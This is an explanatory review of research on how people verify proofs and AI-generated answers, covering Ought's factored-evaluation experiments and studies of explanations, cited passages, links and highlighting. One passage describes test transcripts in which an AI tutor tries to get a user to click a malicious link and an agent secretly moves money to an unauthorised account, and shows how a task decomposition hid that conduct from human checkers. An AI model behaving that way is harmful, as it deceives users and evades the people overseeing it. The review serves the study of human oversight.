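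In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, and tracked their eyes as they read. Three of the six arguments contained clear mistakes. Every mathematician rejected all three, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54 judgments, or 48%. The students also rejected the argument that Selden and Selden regard as a proof in 7 of 18 cases, or 39%, so they hardly distinguished it from the flawed ones.

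The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but the students spent 55% of it looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock think they were working out why each line follows from the one before. To do this, a reader has to notice that a step needs a justification, infer which justification the author had in mind, and judge whether it is valid. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because an eye tracker can't record thoughts. It would explain how the students could read every formula and still miss a faulty inference.

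The mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments. Seven accepted and five rejected the one that Selden and Selden count as a proof. Five accepted and seven rejected the second, and they split evenly on the third. Some objections concerned style. One mathematician thought the first of these arguments had most of the ingredients of a proof but in the wrong order. Others questioned how much a writer may leave unstated, such as the definitions of e and the logarithm used in a calculus argument.

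Larger studies have confirmed that mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, though not about every proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians about one argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), in which 94 mathematicians evaluated five arguments, found a strong consensus that the arguments using standard methods were valid, but disagreement about a visual proof and a computer-assisted one.

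Checkers also differ in method and in what they expect of a writer. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians check arguments and found that they sometimes tested a doubtful step on examples instead of deriving it. They too judged Selden and Selden's four arguments, and they were unanimous on only two, with one dissenter on a third and two on the fourth. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they were told the author was a colleague or a student. Experimenters who score people on unjustified steps should therefore state beforehand how much justification a step needs. This isn't necessary for clear mistakes, since all 12 of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians rejected every argument that contained one.

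Research on learners who check AI-written mathematics is more recent. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues brought a ChatGPT-powered Pepper robot into a primary school to study how 77 pupils responded to its mistakes. Pupils are poorly equipped to check a tutor because they are still learning the mathematics they would need to correct it. The results with student-written proofs may also overestimate how well people find errors in AI text. Selden and Selden's undergraduates often became suspicious because of muddled notation, which a fluent model would probably produce less often.

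### Which mistakes are easiest to see

Mistakes differ in how much a reader must do to see them.

| Kind of mistake | Example | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Version A: 81 × 40 = 3,420 | Redo one line |
| Misread quantity | Version B in prose: all 12 buses are in service | Compare the line with the problem |
| Unjustified inference | A false general rule that sounds familiar | Ask why the line should be true and look for a counterexample |
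| Missing step | Version B as a list: no question about weekend buses | Work out what a complete solution would need |

An evaluator can find a calculation error by checking the calculation, without understanding the rest of the solution. To find a misread quantity, she has to compare the solution with the information it was based on. For example, the sentence "Each bus in service makes 9 trips a day, which gives 108 trips" agrees with the 12 buses in the sentence before it, so she can find the error only by checking the town's report.

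One of Inglis and Alcock's arguments contains an unjustified inference. The argument is meant to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and it relies on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, which leaves remainder 1 but has 3 as its only prime factor. The same claim about remainder 3 is true, which may be why the false one sounds right. Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument.

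When a step is missing, the reader has no written statement to question. Changing Version B from prose to a list of subquestions makes it an example of this.

The order of the table is a rule of thumb. Students in Selden and Selden's interviews caught local errors far more often than structural ones, which supports the order, but the study was small and did not measure detection separately for each type. The types also overlap. Zheng and colleagues describe mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but they did not ask annotators to sort errors into these types because they considered it intractable. An error's setting also matters, as with the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript.

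### What numbered steps do for a reader

Every dataset described here divides its solutions into steps. Dividing and numbering a solution gives the evaluator places to stop and a way to tell a colleague where the problem is, without changing the reasoning. She can also keep track of which steps she has not checked, which is harder with a paragraph she has skimmed. The datasets can't show whether numbering helps people catch more errors, because their annotators did not label the same solutions without it.

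Identifying the first wrong step depends heavily on where the solution is divided into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put a break after almost every phrase, while others wrote long blocks containing several inferences. They removed all the breaks and had another model insert new ones so that each step would hold one complete piece of reasoning. That model changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

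If all three sentences of version A formed a single step, an evaluator could correctly report that step 1 is wrong without having found the multiplication error. If each sentence is its own step, a colleague who reads "step 3" knows which sentence to check. The number of steps also affects scores, because a random guess will be right one time in three with three steps but only one time in nine with nine. Comparisons of localization between formats have to allow for this, or the format with fewer steps will look better than it is.

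Numbering shows the order of the steps but not which steps depend on which. If an evaluator checks each line only against the line above it, she will pass version B, because 108 trips does follow from 12 buses making 9 trips each. To catch the mistake, she has to check every step against the problem, and she can forget to do this even when the steps are numbered. The annotation tool for BIG-Bench Mistake made this checking easier by highlighting every occurrence of a word in the solution and the question when an annotator clicked on it. The researchers found this particularly helpful for sorting words and tracking swapped objects, although they did not measure the gain. In version B, clicking on "buses" would also have highlighted the word in the sentence about the weekend.

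## Checking subquestions and their answers one at a time

A subquestion tree makes it easier to check every part against the problem, because each part has its own question and answer. To check a whole tree, an evaluator needs to do three things, in this order:

1. Read the subquestions without their answers, and ask whether correct answers to all of them would settle the main question.
2. Check each answer, along with anything the subquestion takes for granted.
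3. Check that the last step combines the answers correctly.

If she does only the second in version B of the bus sum, she will accept a total that is 1,080 passengers too high, because all three rows (12 buses, 9 trips, 40 passengers) are right. Redoing the multiplication won't reveal the error, because 12 × 9 × 40 is 4,320.

To test whether the subquestions suffice, she can look for two situations in which all their answers are the same but the main answer differs. In one town, all 12 buses run every day and carry 4,320 passengers on a weekday. In another, 3 of the 12 run only at weekends and the weekday total is 3,240. The three rows are identical for both towns, so they aren't enough to answer the main question. This check is harder than the other two because she has to think of the second town herself. It makes sense to do it first, since there is little point in checking the answers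 if the subquestions don't suffice.

A subquestion's wording can also hide an error. If each bus makes 9 trips, 108 is the correct answer to "How many trips do the 12 buses in service make in a day?", but only 9 buses are in service on a weekday. Errors in combining the answers are usually easier to see. For example, a model might correctly find 9 weekday buses, 9 trips each and 40 passengers a trip, then use only one of the two nines and report 360. In a deeper tree, the checker has to confirm wherever a question splits that the subquestions are sufficient and that their answers are combined correctly.

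### The case for checking parts separately

Dividing mental work in this way is known as factored cognition. Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, set out to learn whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting the work into small pieces and giving each to someone who doesn't know the wider context. Factored decomposition applies the same idea to a model.

The argument for using a subquestion tree to check an answer is that a wrong answer must have a fault somewhere in its tree. Either the subquestions are insufficient, one of their answers is false, or the answers are combined incorrectly. People who can judge each small part correctly will find the fault, even if none of them could follow the whole argument. They can also share the work. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) adds that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

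This argument depends on people being able to recognise a faulty part when it is all they see, but the information that exposes the fault may be elsewhere. The fault may also be very hard to find in a large tree. In an update available as a TYPE III AUDIO recording, researchers who tested debates between people in front of a human judge report that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Each step looks likely to be right, so the honest debater can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere. In later theoretical work, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that existing debate protocols that split a problem into subproblems have the same weakness.

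### Ought's experiments with one step at a time

In its early experiments, Ought had people split up a task and answer the pieces. They had limited time and could pass only a limited number of characters to each other (Ought 2018). Participants called oracles, who had full background information and no such limits, answered the pieces that would reveal least about whether splitting works. But any interesting task needed an extremely large tree, so in March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of experts' answers.

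In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies. The experts could not misquote the review.

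By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Participants did not develop good general strategies for choosing questions. Even skilled participants made mistakes, so Ought planned to give each piece to several people and take a vote. The trees also became very large again. One grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people and still had no final answer after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

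Ought (2020) reports a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims to support the claim, with quotations for each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges saw one step at a time and never saw the review itself. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. This second task is almost the same as the sufficiency check.

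The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps per tree and seven or eight judgments per step. A claim passed only if every step passed. To decide whether a step had passed, Ought had to choose which judgment to use and how high it had to be. The results depended heavily on that choice:

| A step fails if | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
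|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest judgment is under 23% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| The judgment a quarter of the way up from the lowest is under 50% | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |

d′ is about 1.54 for the stricter rule and 0.36 for the other. Ought chose the stricter settings after seeing the data, to keep the number of accepted false claims low, so a new set of trees would probably give a worse result. The judges could still tell some good arguments from bad ones. When people saw only the claim, they guessed correctly on just 20 of 51 claims, so prior knowledge does not explain the judges' success.

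Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the second rule and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was glad to see the politics spread, and in fact the reviewer was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. This is the same kind of mistake as version B. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation showed the gap.

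Other errors were hard to see by looking at one step alone. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were older, one of them a college graduate. That evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation, so a judge who saw only the step had good reason to accept it.

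Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, because judges disagreed so much. It expected larger trees, more varied evidence and different instructions to help. The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which Ought lists. Employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the trees, and some judges saw several steps of one tree. No group read a complete tree with subclaims, so the results can't show whether seeing one step at a time is better or worse than reading the whole argument.

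Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups, but there is no reply on the page.

### How false alarms add up

If an evaluator rejects an answer whenever any part looks wrong, each additional part gives her another chance to reject a good answer. Suppose that an answer and all its parts are correct, but that she wrongly faults any given part 5% of the time. If her mistakes on different parts are independent, the chance that all *n* parts pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so

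chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Number of parts | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Independence means that wrongly faulting one part makes her neither more nor less likely to wrongly fault another. This is probably not exactly true when one person judges every part. If she misunderstands the problem, for example, she may fault several parts for the same reason. At one extreme, she faults either all the parts or none, and the chance of a false alarm stays at 5% however many parts there are. At the other, she never wrongly faults more than one part of the same answer, and the chances add up to 25% for five parts and 50% for ten. Independence is more plausible when a different person judges each part, as Ought intended.

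Splitting an answer into more parts can also make her look better at catching mistakes than she is. Suppose a wrong answer has one faulty part, which she recognises 60% of the time, and she still faults each sound part 5% of the time. She will reject the answer 67% of the time if it has five parts and 75% if it has ten. Her sensitivity rises, but she finds the actual error no more often. The extra rejections come from wrongly faulting sound parts, which an experimenter would notice only by asking her where the error is. Her d′ falls from about 1.20 to 0.92.

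Under Ought's stricter rule, one very low judgment was roughly enough to reject a tree, and each tree received about 32 judgments on average. If the judgments were independent, a 2.7% chance of each being wrongly low would be enough to reject 58% of true claims. Ought also found that mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims under the other rule. A judge who rejects a bad argument for a true claim has checked the reasoning correctly, but that rejection counts as an error in the experiment.

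Splitting an answer is therefore worthwhile only if people judge the smaller parts much more accurately than the whole. To keep the false-alarm rate for a ten-part answer at 5%, an evaluator could wrongly fault each part only about 0.5% of the time. She could also have a second person confirm each fault before rejecting the answer. If each of them wrongly faults 5% of correct parts, and their mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate for ten parts falls from 40.1% to about 2.5%. But if each of them recognises a real error 60% of the time, both will recognise it only 36% of the time.

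### Subquestions with and without their answers

In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022), Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl tested whether subquestions help people predict when a model is wrong. A multi-hop question requires two or more facts from different places. One question in the paper asked for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the educational company Ignite! Learning. Its subquestions were who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who his mother is (Barbara Bush).

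The researchers chose 100 questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. Fifty participants saw different combinations of information and predicted whether the model's answer was right. Each participant saw every combination, but on different questions. The table shows the three combinations that included the model's main answer. The paper reports accuracy and recall, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

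| Shown to participants | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.2% | 33% | 17% |
| The same, with subquestions | 56.6% | 34% | 21% |
| The same, with subquestions and their answers | 63.5% | 45% | 18% |

Showing participants only the subquestions made no significant difference. When participants also saw the subquestions' answers, their accuracy rose by about five points, and they caught more wrong answers with hardly any more false alarms. They still missed over half of the wrong answers.

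Although the displays looked like subquestion trees, the model answered the main question directly and the researchers asked it the subquestions separately, so its subanswers could contradict its main answer. If the model named Barbara Bush as Neil Bush's mother but gave a different name as its main answer, a participant could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about the family. Spotting such contradictions may explain much of the benefit, since accuracy was only 53.1% when participants saw the subquestions and their answers but not the main answer. Contradictions should be less common when a model builds its main answer from the subanswers, as in factored decomposition.

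The model answered 85.1% of subquestions correctly when its main answer was right and 64.4% when its main answer was wrong. Subanswers were therefore useful but imperfect clues to a wrong main answer, because most were correct even then. No participant saw the main answer together with the source text, so the study did not test how well people can check each subanswer against evidence.

The quality of the subquestions also mattered. The main experiment used subquestions from a model that had received hints about the task, and the researchers had filtered out poor ones. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues showed 30 new participants subquestions from three automatic systems, and accuracy was 58.3%, 57.7% and 53.1%. The best of these results was about the same as accuracy without subquestions, although the second experiment used different people and only 60 of the questions. One system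 broke down a question about the French name for a particular war by first asking what the French call "the war", and only then asking which war it was.

### When people answer the subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked people to help produce answers, whereas people in the studies so far judged existing ones. They tested whether people and a model, GPT-5-mini, could do better together than either could alone. They compared unaided people with people who received one of two kinds of help, using 122 questions on which the model had little confidence.

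One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into about nine subtasks on average and gave each an answer and a confidence score. Participants had to supply their own answer when the score was below 0.8, which happened for about one subtask in five. They could also override the model's other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

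| Condition | Accuracy where the model alone was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where it was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. Participants adopted a suggestion from the model 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance.

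The subtasks showed no such asymmetry, but they didn't clearly help in either group. Where the model was right, people shown the subtasks did 7.7 points worse than unaided people (not significant) and 25.1 points worse than people shown the top two answers (significant). Where the model was wrong, they did 1.2 points better than unaided people (not significant).

Xu and colleagues suggest that people rely less on a model when they answer subtasks without seeing its answers. But they describe an interface that shows the model's proposed answer beside each subtask, so it isn't clear that participants worked without seeing them. The model also did most of the subtasks and wrote every final answer. The scores in the bottom row therefore reflect the whole procedure, including the model's mistakes, and are weak evidence of how well people check a tree.

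The results for different kinds of question are more informative, although each group is small and the figures are majority results. Subtasks helped on questions that chain together facts a person can look up separately. On 20 such questions, people using subtasks got 11 right, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the model alone. On 16 questions about long stories, people using subtasks got 10 right, compared with 6 for unaided people, but the model alone also got 10 and answered almost all of those subtasks itself. On 12 graduate-level science questions, people using subtasks got only 1 right, compared with 6 for unaided people. Most of these questions required weighing several expert considerations together, and the participants were not experts. In some cases the model answered every subtask confidently and was still wrong.

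Splitting the task into subtasks produced no right answers on 17 transcripts in which participants had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Unaided people got 9 right, and the model alone got 14. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about half right, so the final answers may not have addressed the question at all. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the task into ten subtasks about gardening, covering topics such as removing weeds and deterring cats. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model was confident about all 14, so the participants answered none of them.

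The decompositions of some logic puzzles had a similar gap, because the model translated each statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle. The researchers recommend requiring every decomposition to include the step that determines the final answer. They also suggest a limit of five or six subtasks, because people may lose track of how more than that fit together. In the gardening example, a participant could have noticed the problem by reading the ten subtasks before answering any of them, since correct answers about gardening would not settle whether the tutor was trying to trick the user.

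## Checking an answer against cited evidence

A person who has never heard of Neil Bush can't work out by reasoning whether Barbara Bush was his mother. She needs a source. Checking a factual answer against cited evidence takes three steps:

1. Find the claim. One sentence may contain several, and each could be false on its own.
2. Read the passage, with enough of the surrounding text to know what it is about.
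3. Decide whether the passage establishes the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample display from an AI fact-checker on whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The model splits the question into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily needs. In its summary for the second claim, the model states that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg. Someone who reads only the summary will probably agree with the claim, but one of the quoted passages gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, which the summary omits. The verdict may still be right, but the passages show that it depends on how much vitamin C the particular strawberries contain.

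An evaluator who follows an argument starts from the model's steps and looks for faults in them. An evaluator who reads cited passages has to draw her own conclusion, and she can do so before seeing the model's verdict if the display hides it until then. The passages aren't neutral, though, because a system chose them.

### Explanations and passages for the same claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The 200 claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool their readers, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, using one of five displays.

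One group saw only the claim. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had retrieved for it. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had received the same paragraphs and stated whether the claim was true. The remaining groups saw either both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

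Overall, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with passages and 59% with only the claim. Accuracy with explanations and with passages differed more when the claims were split by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict, which it did for 78% of them.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
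| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. People who read passages instead did only slightly better than chance on those claims, so their main advantage was that no wrong verdict had misled them. They also took longer, at 2.5 minutes per claim compared with 1.0 for people who read an explanation.

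People shown both the passages and an explanation took 2.7 minutes, with no clear benefit. The rise from 35% to 43% was not statistically significant, although with 16 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real effect. The passages did change how people caught ChatGPT's mistakes. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw only the explanation and still judged correctly most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7%). In the group that saw both, 63.5% relied on the passages.

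The people who saw only passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they had nothing to accept or reject. For them, the last column gives accuracy on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, rather than sensitivity. The same is true of the next experiment.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

Jain, Bridgers and their colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a similar task. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot wrote for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

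The researchers then trained a second model to check the sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they show about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict as the model's confidence.

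This AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online who worked without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people reached 71.3%. Leaving those 280 sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

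Jain and colleagues next tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten experiments with about 72 people in each, and nobody took part in more than one. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different selections from the model's output:

- **Search results:** the model's queries, with links and short extracts.
- **Evidence:** the quotations it had selected, always together with the search results.
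- **Reasoning:** the separate claims and an explanation of each.
- **Judgment:** its verdict.
- **Confidence:** a percentage, and a label of low, medium or high.

The tenth group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, as in a single-round debate. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for the main displays. Changes are relative to the unaided group, and "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

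| Display | All 280 sentences | Where the model's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Judgment | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
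| Judgment and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 69.8% | 86% | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence alone was the only display that clearly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when the model was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the judgment helped even more when the model was right, but the published figures imply that accuracy fell to about 45% when the model was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

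The harm from showing reasoning and judgments together is well supported (p < 0.001). The overall advantage of showing evidence is less certain (p = 0.023), since that p-value is modest when nine displays are compared with the same unaided group. Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other displays, debate and judgment with confidence.

The 64.0% is also not evidence that people can resist bad quotations, because the researchers sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right. A model can select good quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion, in which case the evidence would point a careful reader to the right answer. Testing how people cope with misleading quotations would require sorting the sentences by the quality of the evidence.

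Debate had almost no effect in either direction. The model had no training in arguing for both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the text.

The researchers ran a larger round with 264 people to see how much evidence could add to the combined system. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and majority votes on 84.5%. Combining those votes with the model's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the combination with unaided people and 87.7% for the model alone. People decided only about 15% of the sentences, so a 13-point gain in accuracy on those sentences raised the total by two points. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

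### How the benefit faded with practice

The larger round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of its success. In a later round with the same pool, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. On the 280 difficult ones, they scored 74.1%, almost the same as the 75.1% in the larger round with evidence.

Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference for these more experienced people. Combining their majority votes with the model's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy when they had no assistance and 90.5% when they saw evidence. The full display with reasoning, judgment and confidence was now harmful overall, reducing individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

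Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice on this task and similar tasks for other teams. Weaker participants may also have dropped out, which would raise the average without anyone improving. Either way, a team that tests a display on newcomers can't assume it will still help them a few months later.

Paying for accuracy had an effect in the same direction. The researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. In these groups, accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% unaided and 72.4% with evidence, a difference that was no longer significant. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts when they saw the model's reasoning and judgment.

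### A whole document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared checking answers against selected passages with checking them against the full document. For each of three articles on threatened animals, a model had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. The 162 participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and about 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. One group could open the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the field name and the answer. The third saw a model's explanation.

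The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Shown | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
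| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% | About 2% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people who saw explanations missed far more of the wrong answers and almost never rejected a correct one. d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanations mainly made people readier to accept answers and did little to change their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Someone building a medical database still has a strong reason to prefer passages, because missing an error may be much worse than taking a second look at a correct entry.

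The explanation group was at an unusual disadvantage because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given, even when the answer was wrong. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought it was correct, so they had reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. Despite the instruction, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, which would have helped them. Participants might have missed fewer errors if the model had actually been checking the answer.

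The researchers also looked separately at simple answers, such as a location, and synthesized answers, which summarise or list information from different parts of an article. One article reported that feeding predators near the nests of a bird called the capercaillie cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the false version, breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%. This version is as specific as the true one, so an evaluator can reject it only by finding the real figures.

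For simple answers, the type of supporting information made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also did better than people with three passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). People accepted more synthesized answers when they saw an explanation and fewer when they saw only passages, perhaps because they rejected answers that the passages didn't fully cover. This analysis was exploratory, but the results make sense, since three passages can confirm where a study took place more easily than they can show that a list of threats is complete.

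### Sources behind a link

In these experiments, the passages were on the screen or participants had to open them. Irons and colleagues, for instance, excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting information. Many commercial systems only provide links, which users can ignore.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system. The system's answers were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

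| Shown with the AI's answer | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links without an explanation improved accuracy in both columns. The gain was small because 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened at least one link and 24.2% if they had not. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sources.

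People who opened a link still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant. A reader who opens a link has to find the right passage in a long page. Some participants also wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and a reader who feels that way has less reason to click. If the quotation appears next to the claim, the reader doesn't have to open the link or search the page.

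### Highlighting the facts that a step uses

A designer can also mark the words in the source that each reasoning step depends on. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then put matching tags in its reasoning. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights. The source here is the question itself, not an outside document.

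A test of the effect on readers used 120 tagged solutions to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and the same solutions with the tags removed. Each of the 63 students was assigned to either the tagged or the plain version and had at most two minutes per solution.

| Display | Average time | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
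| Highlighted reasoning | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

With highlights, the students were faster and wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, but they missed many more mistakes. Their d′, which measures how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.39 to 1.14, so the missed mistakes here weren't only due to a greater willingness to accept answers. That is a problem for an evaluator whose job is to find wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because most answers that models give are correct and highlights help when more than about 75% are.

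The bus sum from the start shows how a highlight can mislead. In version B, which counts the weekend buses, the phrase "12 buses" would correctly have the same colour in the town's report and in the reasoning. The words "3 of which run only at weekends" would probably have no colour, since no step uses them, so a reader who looks only at coloured text would skip the words that reveal the mistake. A display that marked the unused facts in the question might help this reader more, but the experiment did not include one.

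### When a genuine passage is not enough

A word-for-word quotation can still lack the information needed to check a claim. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The model answers "Alicia Vikander" and displays a passage about the film that names her. The passage is genuine and on topic, but it doesn't mention that Vikander is Swedish, which makes the answer wrong.

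The researchers tested whether the missing background helps, using 95 people and questions that each needed two Wikipedia paragraphs. People agreed with 61% of the model's wrong answers when they saw only one of the paragraphs and 47% when they saw both. They accepted correct answers about as often in either case. Highlighting the important sentences in addition made almost no further difference (46%). People also became more confident with the extra background, even in their wrong judgments, although the evidence for that is weaker.

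Participants given background that was on topic but didn't help to answer the question rejected 26% of the model's correct answers, compared with 7% when the background was useful. Goyal and colleagues did not find a significant difference in how often people accepted wrong answers. Poor evidence can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors. The passages in Irons and colleagues' study may also have caused false alarms, since people who saw them rejected correct answers more often than people with the full article.

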